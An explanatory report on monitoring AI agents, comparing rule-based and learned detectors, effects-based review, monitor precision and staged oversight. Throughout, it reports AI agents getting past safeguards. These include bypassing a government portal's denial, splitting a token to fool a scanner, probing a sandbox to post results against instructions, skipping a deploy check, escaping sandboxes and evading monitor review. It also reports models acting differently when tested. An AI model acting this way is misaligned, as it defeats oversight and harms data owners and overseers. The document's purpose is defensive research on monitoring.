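None of these three systems keeps an explicit record of refusals, although several incidents in 2026 involved them. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal denied it some of the information. The agent then got around the restriction, opened files that weren't public and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI confirmed in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its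 models had accessed government websites without authorization.

Arora told The Indian Express that a refusal followed by an attempt through another route should have counted as a warning sign. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems also failed to detect the breach, and that the official investigation will examine why. The exact technical steps aren't public, so we can't say which monitor would have caught them.

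OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar, earlier behavior in a model built to work for long periods. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never found it whole. In another case, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post results on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack. A monitor that receives only the last few actions would have stopped seeing that instruction long before the model succeeded. OpenAI has since added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session.

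Most retries are harmless, however. When Sapien blocked an agent on Toolathlon, the agent usually found a permitted alternative on its next attempt, which is what a user would want. A monitor therefore has to compare the new attempt with the refused one. When a login has expired, an agent that asks the user to sign in again has respected the refusal, but one that searches the computer for somebody else's token is still pursuing the access it was denied.

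A simple way to use refusals is to count them. Claude Code sets a limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which Anthropic describes as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. But a single retry can cause harm. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent repeated the command with an option that skipped the check.

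The limit also counts only the classifier's own blocks, so it misses refusals from websites, which arrive in tool results that the classifier doesn't receive. Claude Code could tell the classifier only that a refusal occurred, much as it already reports whether there is uncommitted work. A website could fake a refusal, but that would normally make the classifier more cautious, so an attacker would gain little beyond interrupting the agent.

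A separate record for each agent still isn't enough when many agents share the work. Arora says that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach and that none looked suspicious individually. If one agent is refused access and another tries a different route, the warning sign appears only in a record that covers both.

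## Do rules or learned detectors handle context better?

In some direct comparisons from 2026, hand-written rules made fewer errors than a language model, but in others the model did far better. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the input the detectors received.

A fair comparison of rules and learned detectors uses the same agent for both, because agents differ in how often they do harm. When Wu and colleagues ran two agents without a monitor, GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 52.7%. The tasks and the detectors' inputs also have to match, or the results may reflect the information a detector received rather than its method. The comparison should report the rates of both misses and false alarms, since a detector can avoid every miss by blocking everything.

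### Caper's trial runs

Wu and colleagues published the most detailed comparison in October 2026. It starts with the command `make clean && make`, which can delete build output or source code, depending on the Makefile. Their system, Caper, runs the command first and then assesses its effects.

The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. When the agent proposes a shell command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command, but doesn't give the agent the output yet. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network.

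Software condenses this record into a report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of files that hold credentials. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. If a process produced output or tried to send something, the report also lists what it had read beforehand. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record.

A language model then receives the report, the user's request, the earlier interaction and the command. If it allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent gets the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In one recorded case, the agent ran a script called `check-deps.py` that came with the project. The report showed that the script had read the .env file and then tried to connect to outside addresses, so the model blocked the command.

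The median review took 3.2 seconds, about as long as a review without the report. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

### The two benchmarks

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 716 tasks in which a coding agent could do harm while working on a realistic project. In some tasks, a project file or a tool result contains malicious instructions. Others have no attacker, but the agent may choose a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the rest, a README file, a code comment or a setting shows that a reasonable-sounding request would be dangerous in that workspace.

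Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell. They also corrected the scoring program, which had sometimes counted harmless commands as harmful. For example, it had treated listing scheduled jobs as installing one.

The researchers built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from tasks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool for an ordinary job, such as formatting source code, but the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the request didn't mention. The researchers hid the harmful code in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a safe twin in which the tool does only what the user asked, so blocking it is always a false positive.

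### The systems and their results

The rule-based checker in the comparison was CARE (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It first undoes common disguises, such as encoded text, then scores the command's structure, the type of operation, the paths involved and any match with known attack patterns. CARE allows commands with low total scores, blocks those with high ones, and passes unclear cases to a language model unless the rules have already found strong evidence of danger. That makes it a hybrid, but the model can have reviewed only a few commands in Wu and colleagues' SABER runs, because at least 95% of CARE's decisions there took no more than 0.01 seconds.

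The three guard models were TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard. Auto mode ran in the official Claude Code program with Anthropic's rules and classifier prompt, but with GPT-5.6 Luna as a substitute classifier model. Caper used the same model for its verdicts. The comparison also included YoloFS, a filesystem that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent in every run below:

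| System | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0% |
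| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Neither rules nor learned detectors did clearly better on SABER. Harm occurred in 15.0% of tasks with CARE, 16.0% to 18.8% with the guard models, and 14.8% with auto mode. The confidence intervals for all five overlap with each other and with the interval for no monitor. Caper's rate of 6.7% was clearly lower.

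The gap between Caper and the other monitors was much wider on YoloFS-Ext, where the harms are hidden. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, 62.7% with auto mode, 69.6% with CARE, and 62.7% to 94.1% with the guard models. TS-Guard did worse than no monitor, possibly because it stopped the agent from inspecting the tools. It blocked 39% of all commands in this benchmark but blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of dangerous tasks.

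The blocking rates on twins fit the earlier argument about f(a). TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of dangerous tasks and the identical harmless command in 8.8% of twins. The two rates were also equal for CARE (2.0%) and auto mode (3.9%), and nearly equal for gpt-oss-safeguard (14.7% and 15.7%). Qwen3Guard blocked nothing. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 1.0% of twins.

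The most closely matched comparison of two systems was in Claude Code, where Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's permission system with Caper and kept the same agent and reviewing model. With Caper, harm occurred in 10.0% of SABER tasks instead of 14.8%. The drop on YoloFS-Ext was much larger, from 62.7% to 6.9%. The systems' inputs still differed in more than the effects report, since Caper's model also received tool results.

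YoloFS shows that it matters who judges the effects. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those 66 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. Undoing a change also can't retrieve a password that has already been sent off the computer.

### More dialogue or more evidence?

Wu and colleagues then kept the reviewing model fixed and varied its inputs on YoloFS-Ext:

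| What the model received | Dangerous tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Adding the dialogue cut harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but raised false blocks from 52.0% to 61.8%, so part of the gain came from blocking more often. Adding the observed effects to the dialogue reduced both harm and false blocks.

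When the model saw only the command, it judged largely by how the command looked. It blocked every twin that ran a script or program directly, as in `./run.sh`, but few of those that used `make go`, although the tools did the same work.

To predict the effects, a model read the command and the files it referred to, then described what would probably happen. Prediction reduced harm slightly more than observation did, but the reviewing model still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every twin with a compiled program. The predicting model couldn't read those programs, so the reviewing model couldn't rule out damage.

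These results suggest that missing information matters more than the type of detector. On SABER, switching between rules and models that judged the text of an action changed little. Adding information about the command's effects, without changing the model, nearly eliminated false blocks on twins and more than halved the harm. The researchers didn't give the effects report to a rule-based detector, so the results don't show that judging the effects requires a model. A rule that blocked every command that deletes or overwrites an existing file might have caught most of the hidden harms, but it would also have blocked much ordinary work.

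The reviewing model's ability still matters. When Wu and colleagues showed a weaker model the observed effects of actions, false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model apparently became less likely to block actions without getting better at recognizing damage.

### Where Caper's advantage may not hold

The design of YoloFS-Ext favors Caper, because a dangerous task and its twin differ only in what the tool does. In other cases, the effects are the same but the authorization differs. For example, a report that an agent deleted a branch doesn't show whether the user meant that branch or a colleague's. Some of SABER's data-destruction tasks may be of this kind. With Caper, 14.3% of the data-destruction tasks ended in harm, no better than the 13.0% with auto mode.

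Caper also can't roll back anything that happens outside the sandbox, so it blocks network access during the trial run and reports the attempted connections. For commands that need a reply from a remote service, Wu and colleagues suggest a recording proxy that answers with placeholders, but the command may then behave differently than it would with the real service. A trial run of an emailed report or a payment could show that the agent tried to send something, but not what the recipient's system would do with it.

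Delayed harm is another gap. A program can wait until a certain date or detect that it is in a sandbox, and an attacker can spread a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

The comparison also used only one agent model with the monitors, and each system ran each task once. The researchers built YoloFS-Ext themselves and revised SABER's scoring. Caper did best under the original scoring too, with harm in 9.0% of tasks compared with 16.0% or more for the other systems. The researchers left out Codex's reviewer because, with Codex's default sandbox, most of the harms in these benchmarks would never reach the reviewer.

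### When rules and models receive the same facts

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, ran a small test in which the inputs really were the same. They compared a logic program, ordinary code that adds up risk scores, and an open language model. All three received the same structured facts about 16 tools and decided which tools an agent should be allowed to use. Eight of the tools were malicious versions of real ones, with their harmless descriptions left unchanged. The table shows accuracy as the evidence increased:

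| Evidence about the tool | Logic rules | Scoring code | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Also its system calls | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Also its effects in a mock run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Also an analysis of its source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

All three detectors were right half the time with only descriptions and 88% of the time with observed effects. The source code made them less accurate because it revealed powerful abilities in legitimate tools, such as running other programs, and the detectors rejected some of those tools. A different verdict on one tool changes accuracy by about 6 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

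In a second test, all three detectors correctly judged 20 uses of tools in the context of a task. Ravindran and Deochake had designed the cases along with the policy, so the perfect scores mainly show that each detector followed the policy. Both the language model and the scoring code depended on explicit rules. When the researchers removed the rules from the model's prompt, it wrongly blocked four cases and missed one. When they removed the rules about combinations of actions from the code, it missed four.

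*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared rules with a learned detector in simulated airline customer service. In the rule-based system, a language model turns a company's written policy into rules once, and a program then enforces them. The program takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. In the learned alternative, modeled on *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model read the dialogue before every tool call that would change something.

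The agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the rules and 47.2% with the language model. It succeeded in all five attempts on 32% of tasks with the rules and 38% with the model, but with only 50 tasks, that gap could easily be due to chance. The model made the simulations 74% longer. With a locally run model, the share of tasks with five successes fell to 16%. The comparison measured completed tasks, so it doesn't give the two error rates separately.

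Fixed rules can also use gathered facts. One NOMOS rule for a banking agent allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history, so the agent can refund last week's sender without a new policy for that request. With the NOMOS rules, no payment reached the attacker's account in 288 attack runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Progent, which writes its rules from the user's request, let 5.6% of attacks succeed on the same tasks. Its failures involved requests that didn't name the recipient's account, such as a request to pay a bill "like last month".

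But a payment to a known recipient isn't always authorized. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent followed an injected instruction by paying someone already in the history, and the rule allowed it. A similar shortcut let an attacker create a calendar event when the user had asked for an email, because the rule checked only that the user had asked for some change.

The rules also blocked legitimate work. The airline's policy lets passengers with basic-economy tickets change their cabin but not their flights. The same tool makes both changes, and the rule blocked both. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the rules reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 90.5% to 14.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to tasks in which the agent has to read to find the right user, channel or web address, because the rules require the user to have named it.

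### Why other comparisons disagree

Three more studies report both error rates for rules as well as for a language model. Liu and colleagues tested CARE's rules on 549 shell commands, without the model that reviews unclear cases. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested 170 rules on 300 agent actions. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 text patterns on 216 whole trajectories, half of which contained a violation.

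| Test | Rules: dangers missed | Rules: false positives | Model: dangers missed | Model: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 24.1% | 1.8% | 32.7% | 11.3% |
| Yang | 5.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Felicia and colleagues | 13.9% | 77.8% | 4.6% | 5.6% |

The first test suits rules because most of its dangerous commands come from collections of known attacks, such as opening a remote connection that gives an outsider control of the computer. Many of these commands would be dangerous whatever the user had asked for, and CARE doesn't receive the user's request. The rules did worse on unfamiliar material. The language model beat the full version of CARE on two separate attack collections, by 84 to 69 and 74 to 66 on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision with the share of dangers caught.

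CARE does use some context, namely which path a command affects and whether it reads or writes there. Without this information, its rules caught 52.7% of the dangerous commands instead of 75.9%.

Yang reports that the rules chose the correct verdict (allow, warn, block or review) in 95.0% of cases, and the language model, DeepSeek-V3, did so in 82.3%. The model's false positives and misses can explain less than half of its errors, so most of the rest must be disagreements over when to warn or ask for review. The model missed fewer dangerous actions than the rules did. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on the same test and a later one with 68 rules scored 94.0%, which suggests the rules may fit this test better than they would fit new cases.

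Many of the model's false positives came from missing facts. It flagged copying files to a staging server and changing a non-production system, and Yang notes that it had no project policy or labels identifying each environment. When Yang combined the rules with the model, letting the model raise the severity of any verdict short of a block, misses fell to 0.8% but false positives rose to 9.0%.

The third test gives the opposite impression partly because it counts false positives by trajectory. A harmless trajectory counts as flagged if the detector flags any of its steps, and trajectories averaged about 13 steps. If CARE's false-positive rate of 1.8% per command applied to every step and errors were independent, CARE would flag about 21% of harmless trajectories of that length. The text patterns still flagged a much larger share.

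The patterns' alerts were also badly timed. For the violations the patterns detected, only 23% of alerts came at the violation or within three steps after it, about what random timing would produce, compared with 89% for the language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the patterns' alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, because the patterns matched ordinary code. However, the inputs were unequal, since the model judged each step in context while the patterns only matched text. These results are a good reason not to rely on text patterns alone, but they aren't evidence against rules that check facts such as ownership or destination.

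Learned detectors don't always use the context they receive, either. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 575 errors by a trained guard model and found that the model could give too much weight to a tool's sensitive name or to suspicious text, and too little to what the user had authorized and what the action did.

### Dividing the work

*AgentTrust* (2026), which shares its name with Yang's system, separates threats that rules can decide from those that need a model's judgment. The comparisons above support adding facts that the monitor has to look up, which should come from a source the agent can't influence. For instance, one guard in *TACT-Bench* (2026) has to trust values that tools confirm over users' unsupported claims.

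The table assigns common questions to methods on this basis. Many decisions need more than one method. For example, a lookup may establish who owns a file, and a rule can then block its deletion. None of these studies tested the full set of assignments, and those for ownership and backups rest mostly on incidents and on the general argument about missing facts.

| Question about the context | Main method | How it would work |
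|---|---|---|
| Is the destination inside the trust boundary? | Rule | Compare it with the organization's list |
| Is this action forbidden whatever the user asks? | Rule | Block it before any model reviews it |
| Has a required step, such as a confirmation, taken place? | Rule | Check a record that the agent can't edit |
| Who owns the target? | Gathered fact | Look it up in the system that holds the target |
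| Is this a test or a production system? | Gathered fact | Check which system the session is connected to |
| What will this script or build command change? | Gathered fact | Run it in a sandbox and report the effects |
| Can the action be undone? | Gathered fact | Check for a backup that the action wouldn't also destroy |
| Does the recipient match the user's description? | Gathered fact, then a rule | Compare the account number with the transaction history |
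| Does the user's request cover this action? | Learned judgment | Compare the request with the target and effects, and ask the user if it is unclear |
| Would this message reveal too much to its recipient? | Learned judgment | Read the content, knowing who will receive it |
| Is the agent trying to get around a refusal? | Learned judgment | Compare the new attempt with a record of the refused one |

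## How many flags are right, and how should a monitor be tested?

The error rates in these comparisons measure how often a monitor misjudges actions already known to be dangerous or harmless. But someone who receives a flag needs to know the monitor's precision, which is the share of its flags that are right. Precision falls as dangerous actions become rarer.

### Why most flags are wrong when danger is rare

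Take the rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode in March 2026, a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. Suppose agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor catches 83 of the 100, but it also flags 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless calls, or about 400. Only 83 of its 483 flags are correct, so its precision is 17%. The same monitor looks very different when danger is more or less common:

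| Dangerous calls in 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 41,500 | 200 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

In many benchmarks, about half of the cases are dangerous, as in the first row. A monitor's precision on such a benchmark is almost useless for predicting its precision in ordinary use.

The calculation is simpler with odds. If *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

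odds of danger after a flag = odds before × (1 − m) / f.

Here the last factor is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208. With 100 dangerous calls in 100,000, the odds that a call is dangerous rise from 1 to 999 before the flag to about 1 to 4.8 after it. A flag is strong evidence, but dangerous calls are so rare that most flagged calls are still safe. Reducing false positives raises precision more than reducing misses does. Catching all 100 dangerous calls would raise precision only to 20%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 29%.

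Whether a precision of 17% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. By the earlier rule for weighing the two kinds of error, blocking every flagged call is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about 4.8 times as bad as a needless block. At a precision of 2%, it would have to be about 48 times as bad. Low precision is acceptable in auto mode because the agent usually just has to retry once after a false block.

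Human review costs more, since checking 483 flags at ten minutes each would take about 80 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. Better detection alone doesn't solve this. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. That is a precision of 40%, and it would be lower in logs where reward hacking was rarer.

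Nobody knows how common dangerous actions are in real use, but serious alerts can be very rare. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's internal monitoring of coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months, up to March 2026. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the most severe kind. These counts leave out anything the monitor missed.

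### What 52 cases can establish

The 17% miss rate is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed 9. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the interval is 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%.

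In the example with 100 dangerous calls, anywhere from 9 to 30 could therefore get through. Precision changes much less, from 19% to 15%, because it depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Anthropic measured that rate on 10,000 calls, which narrows it to between about 0.3% and 0.5%.

Estimating the miss rate to within 5 percentage points either way would take about 220 dangerous actions. Halving that margin would take about four times as many. Developers use synthetic dangerous actions partly because real ones are hard to collect in such numbers.

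Even a monitor that misses none of *n* independent cases could have a true miss rate as high as about 3/*n*. In Anthropic's injection tests with Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded, which would limit the success rate to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But they were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, so the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed at least once in ten tries could be as high as 4%.

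These intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't correct for a biased sample, such as one that leaves out dangerous actions nobody noticed.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

A detector's precision can be low on real work. Snowflake's review of its own detector confirmed 21 detections in 610 flagged sessions, a precision of 3.4%. Precision would be 8% if the flags on all 28 unsettled sessions were also correct.

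The 561 sessions of authorized work included defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and analysis of system data. These jobs involve the same steps as an attack, such as looking for weaknesses or testing what an account can reach. To tell authorized work from an attack, Snowflake's reviewers examined the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorization and the outcome. The confirmed cases included people directing an agent toward misuse and agents going beyond what they had been asked to do. Some of these attempts were blocked and others took effect.

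The review gives no miss rate, because it covered only the 610 sessions the detector flagged. With 21 dangerous sessions caught, the miss rate would be 9% if the detector had missed 2 others and 90% if it had missed 200. The flagged sessions would look the same in both cases, so only a search of the unflagged sessions could distinguish them. Snowflake says the results don't represent accuracy in production, because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard.

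Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate in the example with 100 dangerous calls in 100,000. Snowflake reports 98.2% accuracy for the fast decision models in its plans but doesn't give the mix of cases behind that figure.

### How later stages add context

Many false positives are acceptable in a first stage that uses little compute, if a later stage clears them. Suppose the first stage catches 95 of the 100 dangerous calls and flags 10% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000 calls, so its precision is below 1%. If a second stage keeps 95% of the dangerous calls it receives and only 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 of the remaining 190 flags are correct, or 47%.

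That calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. But a second stage that rereads the same record may be misled by the same things. New evidence makes this less likely, so a later stage should gather context that the earlier one lacked.

OpenAI built its internal monitoring this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers, numbered from 0, followed by a human response. The table draws on the accounts in Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, and NDTV Profit:

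| Layer | Method | Context it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the agent's internal activity |
| 1 | Model reviewer | The recent conversation, the agent's written reasoning and its tool use |
| 2 | Investigating agent | The agent's full history, the purpose of the evaluation, and the results of code run in an isolated environment |
| 3 | Automated investigation | Network logs, other system records and information from past incidents |

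If an agent taking a cybersecurity test starts attacking a server, the reviewer in layer 1 may rate the attack as alarming. The investigating agent in layer 2 can check whether the test called for the attack, and layer 3 can check the network logs to see whether it stayed inside the test environment. Layer 3 covers only sensitive work, such as training, evaluations and internal use of Codex. For other work, the investigating agent can alert people directly.

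This system runs alongside the agent without delaying each call, unlike the reviewer that approves Codex's actions before they run. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones can pause the work automatically.

The staged design also saves computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the overhead of one set of filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what that check flagged.

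Even four layers haven't solved false alarms. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training runs can page someone at any hour, alerts on most other traffic are limited to working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic. A correct flag is little use if nobody receives it until the next morning. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

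OpenAI also tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded behavior from the Hugging Face breach. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded the system because of that incident, so the replay is a weak test of how it would handle a new one. In September, the monitors took 15 minutes to catch a model in training that was reaching the internet through DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. That is stronger evidence because the escape was new, though it doesn't show whether the monitors missed other escapes.

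A monitor also misses actions that are never sent to it. OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running on the evaluations in which the Hugging Face breach began. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, tested the version of the system that was in use until July 21. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic meant for monitoring may have escaped review between May and July. An agent could also postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work, because the monitor ran only when the agent returned control to the user. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses. If a monitor never receives 10% of dangerous actions and misses 17% of the rest, it misses about 25% in total.

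### What a 5% sample can estimate

OpenAI also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. This lets OpenAI see what the first stage missed, which Snowflake's review didn't allow.

The monitor in the earlier example misses 17 of 100 dangerous calls. A random 5% sample of the unflagged calls would be about 5,000 calls and would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 17. There is a 42% chance that it would contain none, which might lead someone to conclude that the monitor misses nothing. With a hundred times as much traffic, the sample would contain about 85 of 1,700 missed calls. Dividing 85 by 0.05 gives the correct total of 1,700, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,350 to 2,100. The miss rate is this total divided by the number of all dangerous calls, both missed and caught.

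A sample of this kind is therefore useful for measuring the probes but not for catching most of what they miss, because 95% of it still goes no further. The sample also doesn't cover the traffic that OpenAI watches most closely. According to NDTV Profit, frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer. Measuring the reviewer's misses would require a separate sample of what it clears. OpenAI's post lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods, and these could provide that sample.

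The estimate also depends on the reviewer's ability to recognize danger, because the sample won't reveal a kind of behavior that both the probes and the reviewer overlook. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. In that study, Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also make mistakes. Self-assessment has since found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified.

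Investigating more closely to establish the truth can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which involved about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR relied on AI models to analyze them, which cost roughly $400,000, and still had doubts about whether the analysis was reliable.

### Are people a safe fallback?

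Many monitors hand difficult decisions to a person. Claude Code does this when its classifier has blocked an agent too often. This design relies on people to catch what the monitor can't, but Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers casts doubt on whether they do.

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and approving a dangerous command never made it run. Anthropic's counts also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

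| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column matters most for judging the testers as a fallback. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped only 6, or 5%. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They did even worse on the commands that auto mode missed than on the rest, so they did not make up for its weaknesses.

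The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. Testers with nothing of their own at stake may have been careless, but people who know that someone is evaluating them may read more carefully than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% would depend heavily on how auto mode handled each one.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published as it made auto mode the default. The same article promotes longer unattended sessions and reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose what to measure and did not include needless blocks.

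Other evidence suggests that people's performance varies a lot with the task. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the overeager ones, but they saw only 18 requests, all about everyday matters. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans are easier to judge than shell commands and appear less often.

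The study didn't test a person who receives a flagged action along with the reason for the flag, which is closer to how a fallback works. In the earlier example, 17% of the cases this reviewer sees would be dangerous, rather than 0.1%, so the reviewer might pay more attention. A person may also know facts that the monitor lacks, such as what "finish this up" meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An organization that relies on human reviewers should measure their error rates as it would a monitor's, for example by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that can't run.

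### A procedure for testing a monitor

A developer needs at least two sets of test cases. Matched pairs of dangerous and safe cases show whether the monitor uses a particular fact, and a random sample of real traffic shows how often it interrupts ordinary work. Combining the two sets would give misleading figures, because half the paired cases are dangerous and the safe ones are harder to judge than most harmless actions.

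Each pair should differ in one fact, such as whether an agent runs the same `git push` to a private repository or a public one. Someone has to check that nothing else changed, because editing one fact easily alters another, as in AURA-Eval's scenario about marketing data. The monitor should get credit for a pair only if it flags the dangerous case and passes the safe one. A detector that lacks the deciding fact and always gives the same answer for the same input scores zero. One that flags at random with probability *t* gets both right with probability t(1 − t), which is never more than 25%. A score well above 25% is evidence that the monitor uses the fact.

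The developer should next remove one input at a time, such as the user's request, the trajectory or the repository's status, and rerun the monitor on the same cases. They should count how many verdicts changed in each direction, since an input can prevent misses while adding false positives. If two inputs carry the same fact, they should also be removed together. Removing a long input shortens the record, which can by itself improve a language model's accuracy. Replacing the input with neutral text of the same length separates the effect of losing the information from the effect of shortening the record.

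The final score should come from cases that nobody used to build or adjust the monitor, such as Apollo's second set of attacks, which Anthropic never received. Rewriting a prompt after looking at the results is also tuning. OpenAI found that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught more than those running on two other models, but acknowledged that part of the advantage came from a prompt optimized for Sol. Cases should be divided by task rather than by run, so the monitor isn't tested on tasks it was trained on.

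Error rates should be reported separately for each type of context, including ownership, destination, environment and authorization, because a monitor can handle destinations well and ownership badly without the average showing it. Separate rates require many more cases. If Anthropic's 52 actions were divided into four groups of 13, a group with 2 misses would have an interval of about 4% to 42% for its miss rate. Matched pairs help because a developer can write as many as each type needs.

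Test trajectories should also match the variety and length of those that agents produce in use, as OpenAI advises. This is harder with a live agent, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings. All six respected them less often in the test than in roughly comparable real work with Codex, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the purpose of the test succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting prompt injection. Such test runs would contain more dangerous actions than real use, so a monitor's precision would look too high.

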